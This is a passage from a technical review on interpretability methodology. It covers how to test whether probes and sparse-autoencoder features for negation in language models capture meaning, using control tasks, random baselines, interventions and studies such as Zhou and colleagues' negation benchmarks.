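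A second experiment by Kletz and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of negation. English allows "Sam didn't find any books" but not "Sam found any books". They hid words of the "any" and "some" families and trained classifiers to predict the hidden word's family from the vector of another word. Accuracy was lower, at 57 to 69 percent, but the advantage of using words inside the scope of "not" reached 8.7 points in RoBERTa-large and 7.4 in the smaller BERT model. It was 1.4 and 3.1 points in the other two models. In RoBERTa-large and the smaller BERT model, being inside the scope therefore helped more with predicting the hidden word's family than with detecting "not" itself.

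However, the match with grammar was only partial. "Not" permits "any" only to its right, which is why "Anyone is not going" sounds odd, but the advantage extended to words on its left. The control words were used only to test whether a word is present, so it is unclear how much of this second advantage also comes from clause boundaries. Both experiments used classifiers with two hidden layers, and a linear probe might detect less.

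To check a negation probe on SAE features, a researcher can add a control sentence that has another word in place of "not". For a pair such as "He is not happy with the price" and "He is happy with the price", the control could be "He is often happy with the price". The researcher does this for every pair and trains a second probe to detect "often" from the same token the negation probe uses. If the second probe does as well as the first, the negation score shows only that the model represents nearby words. The control matters most for features that fire in negated contexts rather than on the negation word itself, because these look most like features for meaning.

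Detecting a negation cue is easier than finding what it negates. Tang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the hidden states of a model that translates English into Chinese, to identify cues, their scope and the negated event, such as "response" in "There was no response". The F1 score on test sentences was 0.70 for cues, 0.60 for scope and 0.36 for events. The classifiers found cues best in the lower layers, and scope and events best in the upper ones. Part of the gap in scores may come from the number of labels, since the scope and event classifiers chose between three and the cue classifier between two. Still, a high score for detecting negation, especially in an early layer, doesn't show that the model represents which words "not" applies to.

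### Topic and the surrounding text

In real text, sentences with negation also differ from other sentences in what surrounds them. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, a classifier that saw only the previous sentence predicted whether the next one contained negation with nearly 58 percent accuracy. Tan and Blanco trained and tested it on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, half of which came just before a sentence with negation, and used a standard sentence encoder to turn each into a list of 384 numbers. The accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point over five repetitions.

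Tan and Blanco had already removed some of the easier clues. Where possible, they took the negated and affirmative examples from the same article, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic, such as sport or chemistry. The flow of the text could still provide a clue. In one of their examples, a council criticises a mayor's conduct but still votes to pay his salary. A reader might well expect trouble after that sentence, and in the next one the mayor refuses the salary.

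The classifier also predicted whether the cue in the next sentence was an affix, a single word or a longer expression. It was right 39.6 percent of the time, slightly better than the 33.3 percent expected from guessing.

Tan and Blanco wanted to train language models on this prediction task, and the result showed that there was something to learn. The same signal is a confound for anyone probing for negation. It is too weak to explain a score of 99 percent, but it comes from the previous sentence alone, and the rest of the negated sentence may be more predictive. Words such as "yet", "anymore" and "unfortunately" could help a probe that never detects the negation cue.

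A dataset builder can measure how much the context reveals the label by deleting the cue from each negated sentence and training a classifier on what is left. If the dataset has equal numbers of negated and non-negated sentences, any accuracy above 50 percent must come from context. On minimal pairs like those of Nguyen and colleagues, the two sentences become identical once "not" is deleted, so the classifier can't beat chance. A probe that scores 99 percent on collected sentences and 85 percent on minimal pairs with the same cues has probably learned some topic or style along with negation.

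### Features that respond to a few words

A builder can directly test whether a predictive SAE feature responds to more than particular words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for "reasoning features", which researchers find in much the same way as negation features. They took passages in which a model or a person reasons through a problem, and ordinary web passages. For each SAE feature, they took its maximum activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' means divided by the spread within the groups. They kept the 100 features with the largest $d$ as candidates.

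They then found the tokens on which each candidate feature was most active and inserted a few of them into the web passages. In one version, they added three tokens to a 64-token passage. If the feature represented reasoning, a stray "wait" or "therefore" shouldn't activate it much.

Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45 and 90 of the 100 candidates became reliably more active. These counts include effects as weak as $d = 0.2$. In Ma and colleagues' 14 main combinations, 23 to 66 of the candidates showed a large effect ($d$ of 0.8 or more). They tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the strongest effect, which makes a response easier to find.

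Some candidate features did not respond to inserted words. Ma and colleagues took 248 of these and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. For each feature, the model wrote passages that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate it, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature would not activate. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to phrases typical of textbooks.

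This was a demanding standard because a feature had to respond to reasoning however it was worded, and the model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread over many features or stored in a nonlinear way. Their tests apply to single features, so a probe that combines a hundred features could pass even if each feature fails on its own.

They also offer a reason why SAEs might favour words. Suppose that an activation has two parts, a fixed cue direction $v_1$ with strength $a$ and a part of size $b$ that varies from text to text and is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. For negation, the cue direction might stand for the word "not", and the spread-out part for what "not" does to different predicates, since "not ready" and "not happy" deny different things. The SAE's penalty on activity, with strength $\lambda$, lowers every feature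 by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of what survives from the spread-out part is at most

$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 directions, the cue keeps 0.8 of its strength. The spread-out part has a typical value of 0.1 in each direction, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, so it keeps at most 5.4 percent of its squared size. With 400 directions, it keeps less than 0.01 percent. The SAE therefore passes on mostly the cue, even though the activation contains equal amounts of the cue and the spread-out part.

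This idealised calculation assumes that the dictionary already contains the correct directions, all at right angles to one another, and leaves out how an SAE learns them. It still gives a reason to run every test on a dense probe too, because the raw activations may hold information about meaning that the SAE features have lost.

Token insertion can test a negation feature only if the added "not" doesn't negate anything. Adding "wait" to a recipe doesn't turn it into reasoning, but adding "not" to "The room is ready" usually negates the sentence, so a feature that detects negation should fire. The "not" can instead go in a list of words to spell, inside quotation marks or before "only". If the feature fires just as strongly there, it responds to the word rather than to negation.

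### Token embeddings as a baseline

If a probe passes these tests, its score reflects negation. Step 3 also requires that the information is in the trained model's representation and doesn't come from the input or the probe's own training. Several comparisons can check this, each replacing one part of the set-up with a simpler or random version.

The simplest replacement for a layer's activations is the token embedding, the fixed vector that a model looks up for each token before the first layer runs. The embedding of "not" is the same in every sentence, so a linear probe that reads it at the cue can recognise it without any processing by the model's layers. This would work even with random embeddings, as long as "not" has its own vector. A probe at layer 20 that includes the cue token could therefore score 100 percent even if the 20 layers contributed nothing to that score.

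A stronger baseline is a probe on the sum of the embeddings of all the tokens in a sentence, which depends only on which words occur and how often. This probe may well detect "not", "never" and "unhappy", and even detect that "not" appears with "only", but it can't use word order. "The room is ready but not the lift" and "The lift is ready but not the room" contain the same words, so they have the same sum, and the baseline scores exactly 50 percent on whether the room is ready. If a probe on layer 20 does better than that on new sentences of this kind, the layers have combined the words in a way that depends on their order.

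The baseline is just as weak when the probe is applied to a single word after the negation. The embedding of "ready" is identical in "The room is ready" and "The room is not ready", so a probe that separates the two from the vector at "ready" must be using information added by the model's layers. This is why Kletz and colleagues left out the negation tokens. Leaving them out tests whether information about the negation has reached other words, but not whether the model's training is responsible.

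### Random labels and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained classifier, and with enough weights and examples it can learn things that have little to do with what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and probed it for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag out of the 45 in use, so that "price" might always count as number 17 wherever it occurred. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can succeed on words in new sentences only by memorising the tag for each word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

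$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on parts of speech, but the probe with the hidden layer could have got much of its score by memorising words.

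Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but those on the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. This could also raise the accuracy of negation probes on early layers.

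*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) still defines decodability as selectivity when tracking twelve concepts through the training of two Pythia models. But the standard control has a serious weakness as a test of what a negation probe detects. A probe that learned only that "not" means "negated" would have high selectivity, because memorising one word is much easier than memorising random tags for thousands of words.

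Comparing a negation probe with a control probe trained on random sentence labels doesn't show whether the negation probe detects a word or a meaning. Nothing in the training set can predict the random labels of new sentences, so the control probe scores about 50 percent on them. Any negation probe with perfect accuracy therefore has a selectivity of about 50 points, whichever it detects. The comparison can still expose a mistake such as test sentences leaking into the training set.

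A useful control has to include the shortcut the builder is worried about. Wang and colleagues do this for tasks about pairs of words by assigning random labels to pairs rather than to individual words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state into another run of the model will succeed. Copying early states succeeds more often than copying late ones, so a probe could do well by reading only a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can read position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position predicts as much as before but nothing else does. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, with an average AUC gain of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen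 model.

A negation probe can take a shortcut by detecting only the cue word. To test for this, a researcher can collect sentences with "not", "no" and "never", only some of which deny a given claim, and shuffle the labels among sentences that share a cue. If 70 percent of the sentences with "not" deny the claim, the shuffled labels keep that proportion, so a probe that only recognises cues scores as well on them as on the real labels. A clearly higher score on the real labels shows that the probe uses information beyond the cue.

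Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe has merely memorised, either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a pretrained model by giving it the task through a prompt instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. This method reached 74.48 percent on the random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes in the study, although other tests there had shown that it learned the least on its own. The pretrained model probably helped it learn the random tags, whereas control tasks assume that only the probe can learn them.

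### Random networks and random dictionaries

Even information that reaches a later word may owe nothing to training. Suppose that a transformer has random weights and that its attention spreads evenly over the $n$ tokens so far. Each position then receives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} V e_j,$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$ and $V$ a random matrix. When "not" is among the tokens, it adds $\frac{1}{n}Ve_{\text{not}}$, which points in the same direction in every sentence. A linear probe could learn that direction and detect "not" from the full stop of a short sentence, in a network that has never learned anything about language.

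SAEs can find many features that look meaningful in networks with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. In one version, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. A language model then described what each of 100 sampled features responds to and used the description to judge where the feature would fire.

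In the larger models, these feature descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They failed only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token, such as "not", a new random vector. A sensible label such as "negation words" is therefore not evidence that a model learned anything about negation.

However, features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks stayed tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs found much more structure in trained transformers than in random ones. No single token in a chess position shows a threat such as a knight fork, so a feature tied to one token can't detect it.

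To test whether a probe's accuracy depends on training, a builder could keep the model's embeddings, randomise its other weights, train a new SAE on the result, and select features and fit a probe exactly as before. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that the random network will probably do very well on pairs with and without "not", since a feature for one token is enough, though they didn't measure probe accuracy. If its probe falls to chance on "not ready" against "not only ready but warm" while the trained model's probe stays accurate, training made the difference. Wang and colleagues used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Fitting probes at successive checkpoints would show when in training the accuracy appeared.

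The SAE is also a trained network, so it needs its own baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder directions at random values and trained only the thresholds and decoder. They then used the difference in means to select a single feature and tested how well it predicted properties such as sentiment, language or news topic.

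On Gemma-2-2B, with about 225 features active per token, the fully trained SAE scored 0.70 on this test. The version with random decoder directions also scored 0.70, and the one with random encoder directions scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute these results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 features will align with almost any property by chance.

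They found a similar gap between good scores and correct features in artificial data, where they knew the 3,200 true features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common.

A single feature that predicts negation well is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated negation as a unit. The probe's builder can test this by selecting the best feature from an SAE with random directions in the same way and comparing the two scores. Korznikov and colleagues used harder tasks than spotting "not", with scores around 0.7, so the comparison could come out differently for a near-perfect negation feature. The comparison also can't show whether the model represents negation. The model is trained whichever SAE is used,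 so a random SAE may score well because it preserves information already in the model's activations.

A builder whose probe passes all these tests can claim steps 2 and 3. The probe distinguishes sentences that deny a claim from sentences that don't, even when cue, topic and word count don't help. It uses information that the trained model computes and that neither the embeddings nor a random network provides. If the features also beat those of a random SAE, the builder can add that the dictionary captures the distinction better than chance would. These comparisons don't test the layers after the one probed, so step 4 needs a different kind of evidence.

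## What counts as a model using negation

"Uses negation" means different things in steps 4 and 5 of the argument. A model could use a negation feature only to get its grammar right, and still answer "yes" when asked whether a room described as "not ready" is ready. The phrase can mean at least four things, and each needs a different test.

### Four grades of use

From weakest to strongest, the four claims are:

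1. Decodability: a probe can recover negation from the activations at a given place.
2. Sensitivity: the model's output changes when "not" is added to a sentence.
3. Mediation: that change passes through the feature on which the probe relies.
4. Composition: the feature combines with what the sentence says, across many contents, to produce the reversed meaning.

To reach a grade, a model must also meet all the weaker ones. Decodability covers steps 1 to 3 of the argument and requires the probe to be accurate on new text and pass the controls for cue words, topic and random networks. Mediation covers step 4, and composition covers step 5.

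A test of sensitivity needs no access to the model's internals. A researcher gives the model each sentence of a minimal pair, asks "Is the room ready?" and measures how strongly it favours "yes":

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{yes} \mid x) - \log p(\text{no} \mid x).$$

If $x$ is the affirmative sentence and $x'$ the negated one, the total effect of negation is $T = m(x) - m(x')$. A positive $T$ means that "not" moves the answer towards "no", but not necessarily far enough to change it. For example, if $m(x) = 3$ and $m(x') = 1$, the model is sensitive to negation but still answers "yes" to both sentences.

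To test mediation, the researcher runs the model on the affirmative sentence but gives the feature, $z_f$, the value it has in the negated one, leaving everything else alone. The effect of this interchange intervention is

$$I = m(x) - m\big(x;\ z_f \leftarrow z_f(x')\big).$$

If $T$ is 6 and $I$ is 4.5, changing this one feature reproduces three quarters of the effect of negation. If $I$ is zero, changing the feature has no effect on this answer, no matter how well it predicts negation.

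A feature that only made the word "no" more likely would pass the test for mediation, so passing it doesn't establish composition. If the feature negates the sentence "The door is locked", switching it on should change the answer to "Is the door locked?" from "yes" to "no" and the answer to "Is the door unlocked?" from "no" to "yes". A feature that only made "no" more likely wouldn't produce the second change. In "The door is locked and the window is open", negating the first clause should change the answer about the door but not the answer about the window. If the researcher found the feature using sentences about doors, the same results should hold for sentences about other subjects, such as trains or invoices.

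### Three models with the same probe score

Suppose three models have identical lower layers, which write a 1 into one channel of the residual stream after "not" and a 0 otherwise. An SAE recovers the channel as a feature, and a probe on that feature scores 100 percent on all three models.

The models differ only in what their later layers do with the channel. Nothing in Model A reads it. Model B reads it only to choose between "some" and "any" when continuing a sentence, and Model C reads it only to reverse its answers to questions.

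| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answer to "Is the room ready?" after "The room is not ready" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continuation of "The guest did not find …" | some towels | any towels | some towels |
| Effect of setting the channel to 0 | None | "any" becomes "some" | "No" becomes "Yes" |
| Highest grade | Decodability | Mediation, for word choice only | Composition, for answers |

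Model B's negation feature affects its choice of words but not its answers, so "Model B uses its negation feature" is true but easy to misread. Anyone claiming sensitivity or mediation therefore has to specify which output they mean.

Model C's operation can be written as a formula. Let $s$ be the answer the sentence would support without "not", with $+1$ for "yes" and $-1$ for "no", and let $c$ be the value in the channel. Model C outputs

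$$\text{answer} = (1 - 2c)\,s.$$

The effect of $c$ depends on $s$, as composition requires. A model that only subtracted $2c$ would correctly turn $+1$ into $-1$, but it would also turn $-1$ into $-3$, so a "no" would stay a "no" when it should become a "yes".

A variant of Model A shows why mediation has to be tested separately. Suppose a second channel also records "not", and the model's answers depend only on the second. The model now answers correctly, and the probe on the first channel is still perfect, but changing the probed feature would not change the answers. Correct answers and a perfect probe therefore don't show that the probed feature produces the answers.

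### Harding's criteria for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science face a similar problem when they ask what makes an internal state a representation of something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that many of them accept and turns them into tests for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

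- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A probe tests the information criterion. For a label $Z$ and activations $h$, the information they share is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains of it once $h$ is known. A probe's expected loss on new text can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$. With equal numbers of negated and affirmative sentences, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so an expected loss of 0.1 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about negation.

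For the use criterion, Harding proposes an ablation that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain, because nobody knows which probe best matches how the later layers read the activations. The ablation should also leave probes for other properties almost unchanged. The output must then get worse in a way that fits the property. In one example, a model gives the verb "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the ablation makes the two equally likely, that is evidence that the model uses the difference between singular and plural, but a switch to "was" would not be.

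To test for misrepresentation, a researcher takes inputs the model gets wrong, changes the activations so that the probes give the correct label, and checks whether the output improves. Suppose a model reads "There is no doubt that the room is ready" and answers "no" when asked whether the room is ready. If switching off its negation feature changes the answer to "yes", the feature had wrongly marked the sentence as negated, which explains the wrong answer.

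Model A meets only the information criterion. Model B meets all three if its task is to choose between "some" and "any", and so does Model C if its task is to answer questions. Harding deliberately defines representation relative to a task, so meeting the criteria roughly amounts to showing mediation for a stated output. Showing composition still requires the tests with different questions and contents.

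One objection is that the use criterion ties representation too closely to success. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires robust behaviour rather than success, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances. Someone who always lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round reliably gets lost, partly because of the map. Yetman uses this example against the view that representations explain success, but it also counts against a test that requires ablation to make the output worse. A model that always applied "not" to the wrong clause might give better answers without its negation feature, even though that feature drives its answers. Checking whether the output changes in the predicted direction avoids this problem.

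*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets conditions for attributing beliefs to a model, includes counterparts to the information and use criteria but calls the third, misrepresentation, redundant for its purposes. For negation, the third criterion is worth keeping because it helps determine what a feature stands for. A feature that fires in the "no doubt" sentence is wrong if it stands for denial, but not if it stands for the word "no".

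Nobody can check every plausible probe or every other property, and Harding presents the tests as an ideal that experiments approximate. A researcher can train several probes and treat them as a sample, and can compare an ablation's side effects with those of a random change of the same size. Correlated properties are harder to handle, because the word "not", the denial of a claim and the choice of "any" over "some" often occur together in ordinary text. Unless a researcher finds sentences that separate them, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

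### Information without use

A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Yetman points out that the map doesn't represent the ink, because people don't use that information to navigate. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) lists information that the model doesn't use as one way a successful probe can mislead.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the task, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any decision. They then probed the networks for tense, using other sentences in both past and present. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8 percent, compared with 82.9 percent when the same type was trained on mixed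 tenses. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Most of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense varied in training.

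In a second experiment, the inputs were strings of the letters "a" and "b", and the task was to say whether two strings began with the same letter. Half of the strings also had a "c" at a random later position, which was irrelevant to the task by design. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance.

These networks were older and smaller than current language models, and each had one narrow task. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, so it is much harder to be sure that a property is useless for its task.

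In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) looked for properties that a language model would have no obvious reason to compute. The exclusive or (XOR) of two properties is true when exactly one of them holds. If the four combinations of two properties are drawn as the corners of a square, the two where the XOR is true are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear probe with access only to the two original properties could therefore get at most three of the four cases right, or 75 percent.

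Marks took statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest, and trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B's activations at the full stop. The probes could detect almost perfectly whether a text either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both (the XOR of the two). In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but not their XOR. The XOR therefore passes the random-network control, although it has no evident purpose.

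Marks inferred the lack of purpose from how arbitrary the pair of properties is, and didn't test it by intervention. One reader suggested in a reply to the post that a model may need to combine "not" with other properties to capture its effect. That explanation is less plausible for another pair Marks tried, the words "true" and "banana". Another reader, using a different model and product reviews, got at most 75 percent accuracy on the XOR.

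The finding matters for composition because the truth of a negated statement is an XOR. A statement about whether Oslo is in Venezuela is true if either Oslo is in Venezuela or the statement contains "not", but not both. If a single probe recovers the truth of both affirmative and negated statements, that shows only that their truth is decodable. It doesn't show that the model reversed the meaning for some purpose, because models also contain decodable XORs that serve no evident purpose.

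A logical combination that a probe can read, such as an XOR, may be a by-product of other computations. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a small network that learns to compute other logical combinations of its inputs, and finds that the same neurons also make XORs linearly readable. The absolute values of a probe's weights must add up to 13.3 to read a single input from these neurons and 26.7 to read an XOR, so an L1 penalty would favour the single input.

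The number of dimensions in a model also limits how many XORs can be readable. A commenter on Marks's post proved that reading every XOR of $n$ properties, including those that combine many properties at once, takes about $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. Llama-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which allows for at most 24 properties, so it can't be storing every XOR of all the properties it represents.

Ravichander and Marks both relied on a judgement about what the model needs, whereas Huang and Chang (2025) measured effects directly in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer to count from one to ten black shapes, which it did with perfect accuracy. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and keeps a vector for each, plus a summary vector from which it produces its answer. At each layer, they trained probes to predict the count and exchanged vectors between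 two images, such as one with two shapes and one with a single shape.

| Vectors | Probe for the count | Effect of exchanging them |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, middle layers | Weak | Changes the answer |
| Shapes, final layers | Over 90% | None |
| Summary, middle layers | Over 90% | None |
| Summary, final layers | Over 90% | Changes the answer |

Probes could decode the count from some vectors that had little effect on the answer, and decoded it poorly from others that did affect the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that by the final layers attention has stopped passing the count from the shapes to the summary vector, so the copies at the shapes no longer matter. In the middle layers, the shapes' vectors seem to hold only partial information about the count, which the network still uses. The probes had to distinguish ten counts, whereas the main exchanges tested only whether the answer moved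 between one and two, so a vector could hold too little information for the probes but enough to change the answer. The experiment covers one small model and 20 pairs of images.

In a language model that generates text from left to right, the vector that leaves the last layer at "not" affects only the prediction of the next word, because no later layer can carry its information to other positions. A probe on that vector could detect negation perfectly, yet changing the vector would have no effect on an answer the model gives after the end of the sentence.

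Larger language models show a similar gap between decoding and influence. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for directions that encode which category something belongs to, such as a dolphin being a cetacean. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for organisms identified the right category 80 percent of the time. Steering the model by subtracting the old category's direction and adding a new one's made it prefer the new category only 12 percent of the time. The tests included only facts that the model had answered correctly, so it must have had some way of getting from the organism to its category, but the decodable directions apparently gave little control over it.

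### A negation signal too weak to change the result

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced a failure with negation to the step that reads the encoding. The paper studied CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors with separate encoders and measures how well an image matches a description by the product of their vectors. A search for "no dog" should rank images without dogs above those with dogs. Averaged over many kinds of object, CLIP got such comparisons right only 11.2 percent of the time, far worse than chance, and its rankings for "a dog" and "no dog" were nearly the same. Five versions that other researchers had trained further to handle negation or word order scored between 9.3 and 19.0 percent.

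The text vectors did contain a signal for negation. Adding "not" moved them in a similar direction for different objects, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean an identical direction). To see why this made so little difference, Alshehri and colleagues split each text vector $t$ into a part that lies along the vectors for the objects it names and a remainder:

$$t = t_{\text{objects}} + t_{\text{rest}}.$$

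The match between a phrase and an image is the sum of the contributions from the phrase's object part and the remainder. For "no dog", the object part favours images with dogs and outweighs the remainder. Multiplying the remainder by a large enough factor, without changing either encoder, raised the share of correct comparisons from 12 to 66 percent.

For negation of a single object, then, most of the failure came from how the model uses its encoding. The encoded signal was usable but weak, since 66 percent is well short of perfect. For "neither a dog nor a cat", the fault was in the encoding, because the remainder itself pointed towards images that contain the animals. Amplifying it therefore didn't help.

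CLIP scores an image against a caption with a single dot product of two vectors, which leaves few ways for negation to reverse a ranking. A language model has many more layers after the probed layer, so the same failure may not be common in language models. But the CLIP result shows that a model can encode negation in a consistent direction and still behave as if "no" were absent.

### Does training remove useless information?

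Someone who accepts all this evidence can still reply that being able to decode negation is a sign that the model uses it. Training keeps what lowers the model's prediction loss, and the residual stream has limited room. Useless information can interfere with useful information that shares the same dimensions, so training should tend to remove it. If a model has a strong, clean negation feature, some later part of the model probably uses it.

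Some evidence supports this. When Ravichander and colleagues shrank their networks from 600 units to 10, performance on the task stayed about the same, but the smaller networks held less information about the irrelevant "c". A commenter on Marks's post predicts that useless XORs would fade as a model approached perfect prediction, though no one in the thread tests this.

But training puts little pressure on Model A to remove its unused channel. Nothing reads the channel, so removing it wouldn't lower the loss. Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, but only slightly. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, a weight that nothing else changes takes about 23,000 steps to halve. A probe can make up for the smaller signal with a larger weight, as long as the signal still stands out from the noise. The weights that write "not" into the channel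 may also be useful for something else, which would keep them from shrinking.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often unused information is decodable. If $U$ means that the model uses the feature and $D$ that a probe can decode negation from it, then

$$\frac{P(U \mid D)}{P(\text{not } U \mid D)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(D \mid U)}{P(D \mid \text{not } U)}.$$

Suppose a model is as likely to use a feature as not, and any feature it uses can be decoded. If only 20 percent of unused features can be decoded, a successful probe raises the probability of use from 50 to 83 percent. If 80 percent can be decoded, the probability rises only to 56 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but the second case is probably closer to the truth for the presence of a common word like "not", which is easy to decode even from random networks. A successful probe would be stronger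 evidence for something harder to compute, such as which clause "not" applies to.

Ravichander and colleagues note that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, because a model can't use information that isn't there. Yetman adds that systems with limited resources are unlikely to devote much of them to a signal that carries very little information. Both are reasons to expect that the information a model uses is decodable, but the argument from a successful probe needs the reverse, that decodable information is used. Even a failed probe isn't conclusive, since the middle-layer vectors in the counting model affected its answers although probes could barely decode the count from them.

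Training pressure also doesn't show what the model uses the information for. Next-word prediction rewards attention to "not" for many reasons, including that "any" becomes more likely than "some" after it. Training could therefore produce either Model B or Model C, and it could also preserve a second channel while the probe reads the first. Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention such as amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe can detect and measures how the model's output changes.

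## How language models respond to negation, and where they fail

To find out whether a model that encodes "not" also handles it correctly, researchers need to measure both how well a classifier can decode "not" from the model's activations and what the model answers. *How Language Models Process Negation*, by Zhejian Zhou and three colleagues, reports both and traces part of the computation that links them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier recovers "not" almost perfectly by layer 4 of 32, yet the model answers only 50.5 percent of negated prompts correctly.

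### Decoding "not" and answering correctly

Zhou and colleagues tested models on incomplete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They wrote 81 questions by hand, expanded the set to 162 with GPT-4, and put each question into four sentence patterns, which gave 648 pairs of affirmative and negated prompts. The affirmative prompt has "indeed" where the negated one has "not", so the two have the same number of words. Each pair comes with two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog". A model is right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the other, so it doesn't have to generate an answer itself.

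The decoding test used a linear classifier to tell negated prompts from affirmative ones. Its input was the residual stream at the last token of the negated phrase, here "amphibian", reduced to two dimensions. By layer 4, the classifier's accuracy on held-out prompts was close to perfect. This task is easy because the classifier only has to detect whether the word just before that token was "not" or "indeed". The score doesn't show that layer 4 holds any information about which animals are left once amphibians are excluded.

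The six models in the study each have about 7 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions. The last column of the table shows how accuracy on negated prompts changed when Zhou and colleagues blocked attention in the later layers, as described below.

| Model | Affirmative prompts correct (%) | Negated prompts correct (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Negated prompts correct, late attention blocked (%) |
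|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

### Sensitivity and accuracy

An accuracy of about 50 percent with two candidate answers looks like guessing. The sensitivity column shows that it isn't. Let $y_+$ be the answer that fits the affirmative prompt ("frog") and $y_-$ the one that fits the negated prompt ("dog"), and let

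$$\Delta(x) = \log p(y_- \mid x) - \log p(y_+ \mid x)$$

be the model's preference for "dog" over "frog" after prompt $x$. Accuracy on negated prompts is the share of pairs in which $\Delta(x_{\text{neg}}) > 0$. Sensitivity is the share in which

$$\Delta(x_{\text{neg}}) > \Delta(x_{\text{aff}}),$$

so it counts every pair in which "not" moves the preference in the right direction, however far.

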